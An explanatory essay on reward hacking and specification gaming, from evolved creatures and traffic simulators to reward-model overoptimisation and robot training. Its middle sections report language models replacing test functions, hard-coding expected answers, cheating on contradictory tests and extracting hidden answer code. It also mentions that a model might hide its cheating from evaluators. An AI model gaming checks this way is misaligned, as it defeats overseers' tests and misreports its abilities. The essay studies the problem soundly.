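Calculating how often surprising solutions occur requires a count of all runs, but people don't submit the runs in which nothing odd happened. The rate would be 9% if the 90 submissions came from 1,000 runs and 0.009% if they came from a million, and the collection is compatible with either figure.

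Many surprises also go unreported. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers tend to treat them as bugs, fix them, and publish only the final experiment. Surprise is subjective, which makes it awkward to report in a scientific paper. The collections therefore leave out most ordinary runs and an unknown number of strange ones, so nobody can tell from them how common surprises are.

The growth of Krakovna's list doesn't measure how often such solutions occur either. According to a comment under the Alignment Forum's copy of *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a burst of attention had brought in new submissions. The list also can't show what share of unanticipated solutions are harmful, because it accepts only clear hacks and would exclude cases like the spinning robots.

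Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may well be right, but their evidence is the number and variety of the stories, which show only that surprises happen in many kinds of system. They suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, which would be better evidence, though still self-reported. Later experiments have measured rates of reward hacking directly by counting every run.

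### Whether the designers should have known

Many of these cases look like ordinary carelessness by the designers. If a game gives points for hitting targets, we should expect a program trained on those points to hit targets. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by Knox, Allievi and colleagues, provides some support for this view. It sets out eight simple checks for finding flaws in a reward and applies them to published rewards for self-driving cars. Nearly all the rewards had flaws, which their designers could presumably have found with the same checks.

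But specialists had designed and published these rewards, so a mistake can be easy to find and still get past the people responsible. Booth, Knox and colleagues report that experts typically design rewards by ad hoc trial and error. Experts who work this way rely on seeing what goes wrong in training rather than predicting it. Lehman and colleagues add that hindsight makes other people's surprises seem more predictable than they were.

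Stronger evidence comes from designers who already knew about one loophole and still missed the next. Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that jumped, and he scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose. Some grew into towers instead of jumping. He changed the score to the height reached by whichever part had started nearest the ground, and some creatures improved almost tenfold. When he watched them, he saw tall poles with heavy heads that toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

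People can also miss a loophole even with plenty of time to find it. A digital evolution program playing the Atari game Q*bert found a sequence of moves that made the platforms flash and the score climb without limit. The program raised the record for such programs from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. People had been playing Q*bert for decades, and even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

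How much a designer could have foreseen depends on the cause. A few minutes' thought might have prevented the circling boat. Programmers know that large numbers can roll over to zero, so Feldt could have anticipated that kind of error without knowing where it would occur. Layzell could have ruled out the radio in advance only by listing everything in the laboratory that might affect a wire. The radio was much easier to discover afterwards, because an oscilloscope showed that the circuit wasn't oscillating.

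Checking afterwards works only if the system behaves the same way during the check as it does the rest of the time. Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He tested every mutant separately and removed any that copied faster than its parent, but the copying rate in the main population eventually began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria changed the test to use the same random inputs as the main population. The programs then evolved to do the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance and copied faster afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking how fast each family of programs copied in the main population and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

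## Experiments that vary how hard a system optimises

To test whether harder optimisation makes reward hacking more likely, researchers can train the same kind of system on the same reward several times and change only how thoroughly it searches for a high score, for instance by enlarging its network or training it for longer. If the system then does worse at the true goal, the extra optimisation is the likely cause. Collected stories of reward hacking can't show this, because nobody kept the rest of the set-up the same.

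### Larger networks on a simulated highway

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied how hard systems optimised in simulators of road traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic and the blood sugar of a patient with diabetes, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards, trained policies on them, and scored the results with a true reward not used in training. In their main test, they varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

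In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp. A neural network controls the acceleration of the self-driving cars, and the other cars follow a model of human drivers. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded a closely related measure, high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the self-driving cars so that they never merged and the highway traffic did not slow down.

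An invented example shows how stopping can raise the average speed while making the average journey longer. Suppose that 19 cars are on the highway, one is on the ramp, and all of them have 3 kilometres to go. If the ramp car merges, everyone drives at 20 metres a second and arrives after 150 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 25 metres a second and arrive after 120 seconds. The average speed rises to 23.75 metres a second, even though the stopped car counts as zero. But if that car takes an hour to arrive, the average journey lasts 294 seconds, almost twice as long as if it had merged. The stopped car counts as zero in the average speed however long it waits, but its journey time keeps growing.

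For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those cases, it fell suddenly at the size where the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour and the proxy reward jumped. An engineer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen no trend that predicted these sudden drops.

The other four proxies did no such harm. One of them rewarded the plane in Riverraid for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks flew so much better that they also scored more points in the game. (Some policies found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game carried on, so it survived without having to fly.)

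Pan and colleagues tested three other ways of making a system more capable, each in one simulator, to see whether they had the same effect. Longer training in Riverraid first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic simulator, more testing for infections gave the policy better information but slightly lowered the true reward.

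Most of the flawed proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, even under the trained policies, so checking that the two usually rise together is not enough to rule out reward hacking.

Some of the harm depends on what the researchers chose to count. In the epidemic simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counted as a worse result because the true reward penalised the political damage of restricting people before they could see much sign of infection. Someone who cared only about health and the economy might have preferred the larger networks.

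### Choosing the best of n answers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a smoother decline and fitted a formula to it. They studied reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use them to train language models on tasks that are hard to score automatically.

The researchers used a large reward model in place of people, because measuring people's real preferences at every stage of training would have cost too much. They had the large model pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on those choices. The large model's score was the true goal, and a smaller model's score was the proxy. Running the large model cost little, so the researchers could check the true score as often as they liked.

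One way to optimise the proxy is to generate n answers and keep the one it scores highest. A larger n means a harder search. To measure how far this moves the answers from the language model's usual ones, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For the best of n answers, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm. They called its square root d and found that the true score follows this curve:

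true score = d(α − βd)

The experiment determines α and β. Roughly, α sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and β sets how quickly further optimisation makes them worse. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and sets the starting policy's average score to 0.

| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
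| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The score is 1 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.75 at d = 1, before the peak, and 3 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.75 at d = 3, after it. So with these values, choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six, although the proxy score keeps rising.

Reinforcement learning gives a slightly different curve:

true score = d(α − β log d)

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the true score is 1.45 at d = 2, peaks at 1.79 when d is about 4.5, and falls to 0.79 at d = 10. The values of d are not comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy for the same improvement. The second formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope grows without limit.

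The best evidence for the first curve is that Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted well when they tested it with up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the second curve also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Collecting more preference data helped, but no equally tidy rule describes its effect, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

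### Why the true score falls

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in the true score on their own. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus a random error, and the true score and the error follow bell curves with equal spread. Choosing the highest proxy score then partly selects for lucky errors, so on average only half of any gain in the proxy is real. The true score would rise more slowly than the proxy, but it wouldn't fall.

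The true score falls only if the proxy is wrong in a more systematic way about unusual answers. If longer answers were usually better in the examples a reward model was trained on, it may keep giving higher scores to longer answers far beyond the point where length helps. Harder optimisation finds more of these answers. Gao and colleagues think this is the main reason for the fall, and their larger proxies, which should make fewer such mistakes, did have smaller values of β.

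One sample question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy gave its highest score to a sponge among ten answers, a tornado among 100, and a pothole among 30,000. The large reward model, which served as the "true goal" in this experiment, scored the pothole slightly higher than the sponge, 0.55 against 0.48. It therefore made mistakes of its own, and the curves don't measure the gap between its scores and people's preferences.

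Larger policies didn't make the problem worse here, unlike in the traffic simulator. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true score at almost the same d, though two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend. Both models were already capable before the experiment started, whereas the smallest traffic networks may have been too limited to learn the exploit.

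Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point worked about as well as stopping training early, and did not give a better true score at any given distance. Collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model several times during training should help more. With the invented constants, reaching d = 10 in four equal rounds would give a true score of 6.3 instead of 0.79. But this calculation assumes α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

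### Language models that replace their own tests

Programming tasks provide a clearer true goal than preferences do, because researchers can run the finished code on tests that the model can't change. *Steering RL Training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small language model that received a reward for solving programming problems. A function called run_tests() checked each solution. If the model's answer included its own function with that name, the model's version replaced the real one. The instructions mentioned run_tests() but didn't say that the model could replace it.

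Before training, the model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 updates, it hacked the reward in 79% of them. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but replaced the test function anyway. Models trained the same way without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time, so the opportunity to earn reward by hacking caused the change.

The run also resembles the earlier arithmetic, with a long wait followed by a steep rise. Each update used 256 answers. At the starting rate of about one attempted hack in 1,100 answers, roughly one batch in five would contain an attempt, so the first should have appeared within a handful of updates. But hacks took 80 to 100 updates, or 20,000 to 26,000 answers, to outnumber correct solutions.

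Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that the outcome depends on what a model has learned beforehand. Their models had to combine a set of numbers to reach a target and submit their work in two files, one with the problem and one with the test. A model could earn the proxy reward by solving the problem or by editing either file. The researchers determined the true reward by checking the original arithmetic.

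With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to hack. The researchers then trained the other models to imitate solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini, before applying reinforcement learning again. They had kept every o4-mini solution that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these (fewer than 200 of 15,599) had passed by cheating. The models still hardly ever hacked after imitation training, but after reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B hacked in 96% of cases when it always chose its most probable output and in 85% when it sampled more randomly.

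When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and repeated the training, Qwen2.5-7B's hacking stayed near zero. The hacking therefore depended on those examples rather than on imitation training in general. In terms of the rare-solution formula, a plausible explanation is that a few examples raised the chance of trying a hack, and the reward then made hacking common. However, Llama 3.1-8B received the same examples and hardly ever hacked.

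The hacking also spread to HumanEval, a different set of programming problems. Among answers that passed the tests the model could see, hacks rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4% to 41% for a version specialised in code. On these problems the models wrote the expected results directly into their solutions instead of replacing the tests, so they had apparently learned something more general than one trick. However, another AI model identified these hacks, and its labels agreed only moderately to substantially with those of human judges.

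Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce hacking so easily. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models trained on about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit learned to hack very slowly unless the instructions asked them to look for exploits. This is likely because every problem in the Qwen3-4B experiment had the same loophole, so one trick always worked. With 26 types, a model has to learn more than one trick or a general tendency to look for exploits.

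A model's earlier training can also confuse these comparisons. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) notes that many recent models have already had reinforcement learning before an experiment begins. It therefore uses models from late 2024, so that any hacking it finds should come from the experiment's own training.

There is less evidence from outside programming. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that training a model to write for an automated judge raised a measure of repeated phrases from 11.51 to 13.58. Another training method that increased the difficulty gradually and compared answers in pairs lowered it to 7.52. Repetition may be a sign of reward hacking, but it doesn't measure quality directly.

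### What reduced the hacking

Khalifa and colleagues found that removing the cheating examples worked best and gave the highest true reward, with the model solving about 78% of problems. Giving hacks a smaller reward than honest solutions also worked and let the model keep improving. Strict instructions not to change the tests stopped the hacking during training, but the model stopped solving problems altogether.

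In the Qwen3-4B experiment, penalising every hack reduced the hacking rate to about 0%, and excluding hacked answers from training reduced it to 0.9%. Both methods relied on detecting hacks correctly. When the researchers deliberately made the detector wrong 10% of the time, the penalised models hacked in 15% of cases on average, with most of the hacking in one of the three runs.

In inoculation prompting, researchers tell the model during training that exploiting the loophole is acceptable, and remove that instruction afterwards. This is meant to stop the model from learning to hack without being asked. It nearly eliminated hacking in the number game, though the model solved fewer problems for part of the training. Results with Qwen3-4B varied widely from run to run.

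Instructions can have a large effect on finished models too. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed programming tests so that they contradicted the written task. A correct solution would fail, so any model that passed must have cheated. One set of instructions told the model to follow the task and pass all the tests. A stricter set told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong, which reduced the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 92% to 1% and that of its o3 model from over 85% to 33%. Some of the cheating under the looser instructions may have been an attempt to satisfy two conflicting requests.

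More attempts made cheating somewhat more common. On a harder set of tasks based on real software projects, letting models submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, and the success rate on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%. Letting models stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but the models did worse on legitimate tasks.

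A model can also discover a hack without further training, if it remembers earlier attempts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that language models playing a series of text games often found the available hack only after several wins and losses. Models hacked more often in games that followed a hack. Remembering the trick probably helped, but some models and games may have been more prone to hacking from the start. Two of the five models tested never hacked in this set-up.

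### Eleven hours or more than 270

Reward hacking can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a software task by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In a June post, METR (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

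The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these cases:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measure of the model's abilities. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so 11.3 hours could be too low. Counting cheating as success could make the estimate too high. There were also few long tasks. Only five of the 228 would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

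The cheating rate includes only the cheating METR detected, and METR thinks the wording of its instructions can affect the rate. It warns that a future model with a lower rate might just be better at avoiding detection. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Updates and hours

None of these experiments tested speed separately from the amount of training. Each Qwen3-4B run, for example, produced 51,200 answers in about three hours on four graphics processors. To test whether speed itself matters, researchers could keep the number of updates the same, vary how long they take, and let people inspect the system and intervene at fixed times.

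Pan and colleagues varied how coarsely the simulator rounded a car's acceleration, so their result concerns precision. It doesn't test reaction speed, although they mention a car that can correct its course every millisecond instead of every second.

The experiments also took place only in simulators, text and code. Repeating them on physical robots would be slow, because the researchers would need to measure the true result at many levels of optimisation. If one attempt took a minute, choosing the best of 60,000 attempts would take a single robot about six weeks, running continuously.

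## Robots that practise in simulation and robots that practise in the real world

A robot can practise in a simulator, where thousands of copies can train at once and falls do no damage, or on its own hardware in real time, with someone nearby to pick things up. Simulated practice is far quicker, but the policy also learns from any errors in how the simulator models the real world. Since 2025, engineers have taught robots difficult skills both ways.

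### From the simulator to the real robot

Sim-to-real transfer starts with a computer model of the robot, which includes the weight of each part, the range of each joint and the response of each motor. A graphics processor then runs thousands of copies of the model at once, all using the same policy.

A policy trained only on this one model would probably do badly on the real machine. Suppose the simulated arm practises throwing a 50-gram ball at the bucket, but the real ball weighs 60 grams. Training adjusts the throw to suit the lighter ball, so the real throws fall short. The engineer could weigh the ball, but could not measure everything else that affects the robot.

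Engineers therefore randomise the physics. One simulated arm gets a 40-gram ball and another gets a 75-gram one, while friction, motor strength and sensor delays also vary from copy to copy. The policy has to learn a throw that works for most balls, or to adjust the throw to how the arm moves under the weight. If the range of variation is wide enough to include the real robot's physics, the policy should work on that robot too.

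Randomisation makes the task harder, so the policy usually needs more practice. It also covers only what engineers thought to vary. An arm that has practised with balls of every weight is still unprepared for a draught if the simulated air never moves. Layzell's evolved radio depended on this kind of overlooked effect.

After training, engineers copy the policy to the real robot and see what goes wrong. They then correct the simulator and train again, often several times. According to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, this loop is why short training runs matter so much. Ten rounds of training would take two and a half hours with 15-minute runs, but ten days with day-long runs.

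### Fifteen minutes of training for a humanoid

For the 15-minute result, researchers, most of them at Amazon, trained two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, to walk at a commanded speed and direction. They used a single RTX 4090, a graphics card made for home computers, to simulate thousands of robots and run the learning algorithm.

One study compared PPO, the usual algorithm for training robots to walk in simulation, with FastSAC and FastTD3. Unlike PPO, these two reuse old experience, which helps because rough ground is slow to simulate. Both produced good walking policies within 15 minutes, much sooner than PPO. PPO struggled most when the simulator pushed the robots every one to three seconds.

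FastSAC also gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied and adjusts the size of that bonus during training, while FastTD3 adds random noise to the actions. FastSAC did slightly better in several of the walking tests, and the researchers think this is because it explores better.

Designers of humanoid robots often use more than 20 reward terms, many of which prescribe exactly how the robot should move. The researchers used fewer than ten:

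| Reward or penalty | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Reward for matching the commanded speed and turning rate | Makes the robot walk where it should |
| Reward for each step without a fall | Keeps it on its feet |
| Reward for lifting the feet to a suitable height | Guides the swing of the leg |
| Penalty for tilting the torso | Keeps it upright |
| Penalty for straying far from a default pose | Prevents extreme joint positions |
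| Penalty for crossing or twisting the feet | Keeps the feet parallel and apart |
| Penalty for sudden changes in its actions | Smooths the movement |

The reward terms for speed and turning matter most, because a robot rewarded only for staying up could do very well by standing still. The penalties start small and grow as the robots stay up for longer, so a robot can move clumsily while it learns to balance. An episode ends as soon as any part of the body except the feet touches the ground.

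A reward with few terms specifies less of the movement, which in principle makes an unexpected gait more likely. The researchers limited this by penalising odd postures and adding mirrored experience to the training data, so that the robots would walk symmetrically.

The researchers also randomised the robots' weight, the friction, the delay before an action takes effect and the settings that control the joints. The simulator pushed each robot every 5 to 10 seconds in the ordinary version of the task. It gave a new command every 10 seconds. One command in five was to stand still, because a robot that has practised only walking may never learn to stop.

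The policies worked on both real robots. In a harder project, the researchers trained the G1 to copy recorded human movements, using 16,384 simulated robots and four larger graphics processors. The real G1 lifted a box and performed a dance of more than two minutes. The training curves measure reward in the simulator, and the real robots appear in videos. This is good evidence that the skills transfer, but it doesn't include how often the robots fall. The 15 minutes cover one training run, with settings the researchers had already tuned.

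### Learning table tennis one shot at a time

Unlike a walking robot, a table tennis robot has an opponent who is trying to make it miss. *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sony AI trained Ace, an arm with two sliding joints and six rotating ones, to deal with this. Nine cameras around the court locate the ball 200 times a second, and three more follow it through moving mirrors to measure its spin from the logo printed on it.

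Ace learned to rally by practising single shots, without ever playing a point. Each training episode began with the ball flying towards the robot and ended when Ace hit or missed it, when the ball went out of play, or when Ace's movement would have caused a collision. Some of the incoming shots imitated recordings of human players, and a program generated others.

The reward depended on whether Ace missed the ball, hit it without returning it, or returned it successfully. Successful returns could also earn reward for spin or for landing where Ace was supposed to aim. Ace got no reward for winning the point, because that would have required a simulated opponent that played realistically, and Dürr and colleagues had no such model of human play. They instead rewarded good shots as a proxy for shots that help to win.

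In Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), Michael Spranger, the company's president, describes the robot as improving by playing against itself, or self-play. However, the method in the Nature paper trains it on single shots with no opponent.

Ace's algorithm trains two networks together, and the most unusual part of the training is that they receive different information. The policy chooses the movements, and the critic estimates how much reward a movement will lead to. Training shifts the policy towards movements that the critic rates highly. The critic isn't used in matches, so it can use information that the real robot will never have.

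Ace's critic evaluates the policy's choices using the ball's exact position, speed and spin, which the simulator provides. The policy receives only a short history of measurements, with delays, errors and gaps like those of the real cameras, and has to learn to work out from them where the ball is going. Dürr told Sony AI that he hadn't believed this could work on a physical robot, and that the results "totally blew my mind". Researchers on the project's perception and control teams had developed the approach, and its results persuaded the rest of the group to adopt it.

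The training program also uses each shot more than once. It adds a mirror image, so Ace can also learn about shots on the right from a shot on the left. When a shot misses its target, the program stores a second copy in which the place where the ball landed was the target. For example, if Ace aims at the left corner and the ball lands in the middle, Ace can use the second copy to learn how to hit the middle.

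Ace's serves came instead from a genetic algorithm, a form of digital evolution, which searched for effective serves in the simulator. The real robot then performed them against expert players, and the researchers kept those that were hard to return and that Ace could perform with a failure rate of 5% or less.

### Results against people

In April 2025, Ace played five elite players, who had each trained intensively for more than ten years. It won three of the five matches and seven of the 13 games. It also played two professionals from the Japanese league and lost both matches, winning one game out of seven. The networks that controlled Ace during rallies did not change during play, but against the professionals Ace adjusted its choice of serves as a match went on. A program raised a serve's score when Ace won the point and lowered it when Ace lost, and was more likely to choose serves with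 higher scores.

Ace takes about 20 milliseconds to go from seeing the ball to moving, compared with about 230 for elite players. When one ball clipped the net, Ace began to change its movement 49 milliseconds after the contact and returned the ball, even though such bounces are rare and hard to simulate.

Ace reacted quickly, but its fastest shot travelled at 16.4 metres a second, slower than the fastest shot it returned, which travelled at 19.6. People tended to win points with shots faster than their usual ones, whereas Ace's winning shots were about as fast as its other returns. Dürr and colleagues concluded from this that Ace won by being consistent.

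Sony AI reported a much better set of results a year later. In Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), Ace beat seven of eight professionals with current or recent world rankings at least once between February and April 2026. The main text credits licensed umpires with officiating all of these matches, but a note under the results describes five of the nine sessions as internal assessments with no outside umpires:

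| Opponent | Best world ranking | Date in 2026 | Matches Ace won | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao (women's) | 195 | 17 February | 100% | No |
| Shiomi (women's) | 32 | 26 February | 75% | No |
| Ono (men's) | 296 | 4 March | 0% | No |
| Shiomi (women's) | 32 | 18 March | 100% | No |
| Okano (men's) | 179 | 18 March | 100% | No |
| Kihara (women's) | 13 | 25 March | 100% | Yes |
| Ryuzaki (men's) | 99 | 25 March | 33% | Yes |
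| Igarashi (men's) | 211 | 25 March | 50% | Yes |
| Hirano (women's) | 5 | 21 April | 100% | Yes |

The sessions with outside umpires are enough to show that Ace can beat professionals, including two of the strongest women it faced. The results against men are mixed. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, guessed after her match that Ace might rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men.

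Most of these players had never faced Ace. The Go programs described earlier also looked almost unbeatable until someone had time to search for a weakness. Shiomi is the only player in the table with two sessions, and she did no better in the second, but one player is too few to show whether experience against Ace helps.

Ace improved between 2025 and 2026 partly because Sony AI took more than 4 kilograms off the robot and gave two joints stronger motors. Sony AI also made the networks larger and added shots from the earlier matches, and from internal matches against professionals, to the training data. Simulated practice may take little time, but collecting these shots required matches against strong human players and took most of a year.

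The work on serves also gives some evidence that randomisation helps. In the original system, every simulated serve started from the same ball toss. When Sony AI varied the toss in the simulator, far fewer of the resulting serves failed on the real robot.

### Ace's unplanned habits

Dürr and colleagues quote the former Olympic player Kinjiro Nakamura on the shot he had thought impossible, but they don't describe the shot, explain how Ace came to play it or say whether it surprised them too.

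There is better evidence that Ace surprised its designers by tending to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than people do, even when it would be better to step back and wait. Dürr told Sony AI that this "just emerged" from the learning process and is "something that we don't particularly like", because it may limit the variety of Ace's shots.

Ace's training suggests how this could happen. Each episode ends after one return, so an early hit gets the same reward as a later one that lands equally well. Any disadvantage of always playing the same way would appear only over a whole match, and Ace never played one in training. Dürr also thinks better exploration would make Ace's timing more human, which suggests that Ace may have settled on early hits before trying the alternatives enough.

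Early hitting is an unanticipated solution, but calling it reward hacking would be misleading because Ace does return the ball. The habit may also help by giving the opponent less time. It resembles ANYmal's leg-dragging, which achieved the designers' goal in a way they didn't want.

For the 2026 matches, Sony AI added a reward for anticipating the ball and moving into a good position to hit it. The reward grows with the time between the bounce and the hit, so it may also encourage Ace to wait longer. But Sony AI says the reward is meant to help Ace cope with faster opponents, and in April 2026 Dürr still described hitting early as one of Ace's habits.

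### Too much air resistance

Ace's simulator calculates how air resistance slows the ball. The designers discovered only after Ace had played increasingly strong opponents that the simulator overestimated the resistance on very fast shots. As a result, Ace's hardest smashes landed on the table in the simulator but flew too far in reality.

The published model sets the force of the air with this formula:

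drag = ½ × air density × drag coefficient × cross-section of the ball × speed²

The drag coefficient depends on how air flows around the ball, but the model fixes it at 0.55. At that value, the drag on a ball travelling at 20 metres a second is about six times the ball's weight. If the true drag is 10% lower, the real ball travels about 2.54 metres in the time the model predicts for 2.5 metres. The table is 2.74 metres long, so a smash aimed near the far edge could easily miss the table.

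One plausible explanation is that the drag setting of 0.55 suited ordinary shots but was too high for the fastest ones. The designers could not have found this by running more simulated shots. A policy that practises a million smashes in a simulator with the wrong drag gets better at hitting smashes under that drag. Its smashes will also land on the table in every test there, because the tests use the same wrong drag.

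Ordinary rallies on the real robot wouldn't have revealed the error either if the shots were too slow. Each improvement to Ace made rallies faster, which let the designers take measurements at speeds they had not tested. They then corrected the simulator's physics and trained Ace again. A fixed policy can therefore seem reliable for a long time, then start to fail when conditions go slightly beyond those it was tested in.

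Simulator errors affected both the hide-and-seek players and Ace. The seekers won by surfing on boxes, an impossible way of moving, while Ace learned to hit the ball as the simulator required. Engineers who watch simulated behaviour may notice the first kind of error because surfing on a box looks strange, but they may miss the second because a smash that lands on the table looks normal.

### A hundred hours on real hardware

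A robot that practises in the real world avoids errors in how a simulator models drag. But it has to wait for each attempt to finish. A person then usually has to put the objects back and perhaps clean up a spill, whereas a simulator can reset the scene instantly.

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, trained real robot arms on eight tasks. The arms learned to push a T-shaped block into position, bowl, pour, unscrew a nut, fold a towel, fold a box, put oranges into a juicer and take them out. The training had three stages:

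| Stage | Attempts | Hours | Average success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People operate the robots by remote control, and the policy learns to imitate them | 804 | 12.5 | 67.8% |
| The robots practise, and the policy learns from a growing store of attempts | 3,965 | 45.3 | 91.8% |
| The robots practise more, and the policy learns from its latest attempts | 3,037 | 39.5 | 100% |

The 67.8% figure is for the better of two policies that learned only by imitation. Starting with imitation made practice safer and gave the robots some successes to build on. A robot moving at random would almost never fold a box, so it would hardly ever earn a reward.

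During the second stage, the program tested each proposed change in a learned model of the task. It accepted the change only if the model predicted an improvement of at least 5%. This caution matters on real hardware, where a bad update can waste a day or damage the robot. The last stage dealt with the rare remaining failures. Lei and colleagues kept it fairly short because it needed the most human work for resets and adjustments.

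For every task except pushing the block, a person watched each attempt and pressed a key if it succeeded. The keypress gave the main reward, and there were small penalties for taking too long and for jerky movements. These judges could see the real scene, rather than a camera view like the one in which a simulated hand appeared to succeed by hovering in front of an object. They would also have noticed any strange behaviour at once.

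The finished robots succeeded in 1,000 out of 1,000 trials, although that record may not rule out rare failures. The total combines results from two versions of the policy, one of which calculates its actions faster, and 250 of the trials were towel folds by the faster version. Lei and colleagues did not test that version on removing oranges, because it made unsafe movements more likely.

With practice, the robots also improved on what they had copied from people. In the same amount of time, the robot finished the block task 20 times, the expert who had supplied the demonstrations 17 times, and a beginner 13 times. Both people were operating the robot remotely, which is harder than using their own hands, so this doesn't show that the robot pushes blocks better than a person does. A policy that had also practised folded a box in about 41 seconds, while one that had only imitated people took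 65.

The skills held up fairly well when conditions changed. The pouring robot, which had practised with nuts, succeeded 90% of the time with water. With a differently shaped container, it succeeded only 60% of the time, even after extra training. Such training took one to three hours per task. A juicing robot worked in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure.

### Using one task to set up the next

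Human supervision limits how long a robot can practise. Lei and colleagues name resets and recovery as remaining bottlenecks. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid most resets by changing what the robot practises next. In their system, FIND, one robot arm practises eight tasks in four pairs, such as putting a cube into a bowl and taking it out. Once the cube is in the bowl, the scene is ready for the robot to practise taking it out.

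The loop works as follows:

1. An AI model that understands images, GPT-5.6 Terra, looks at the table and works out which of the eight tasks are possible.
2. The program chooses one of these at random, with better odds for tasks at which the robot has recently done badly.
3. The robot attempts the task.
4. GPT-5.6 Terra compares pictures from before and after the attempt and decides whether it succeeded.
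5. That decision becomes the reward, and it also changes the odds for the next choice.

The robot already had some skill when practice began. Its main policy was π0.5, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Fang and colleagues had trained this network further on 400 demonstrations, and they left it unchanged during practice. A smaller network learned corrections of limited size, and the robot used a correction only when a critic predicted that it would help.

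Over five training runs, the average success rate, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, and a person had to step in 30 times. In 21 cases the robot had dropped something in an awkward position, in seven it had got objects stuck together, and in two an object had ended up out of reach. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

Using an AI model as the judge creates an opportunity for reward hacking, because the robot could learn to produce pictures that look like success. GPT-5.6 Terra judged all 100 test pairs correctly, but a learning robot may eventually find a kind of picture that the test left out. There is no sign of this in the results. The AI judge's final success rate was 70.4%, slightly below the human one, and it should have been clearly higher if the robot had learned to fool the judge.

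FIND works only when one task leaves the table ready for another. A robot can take a cube back out of a bowl, but it can't undo pouring water or breaking an egg. Fang and colleagues also assume that the robot can already do each task some of the time, so FIND improves existing skills rather than creating new ones from scratch.

### How much the physical world slows learning

ANYmal's training fitted 34 days of simulated walking into less than 20 minutes, roughly 2,500 times as fast as one real robot could have done it without stopping for repairs or charging. At that rate, the RL-100 robots' 85 hours of practice would take about two minutes, though cloth, liquids and camera images are harder to simulate than a walking robot.

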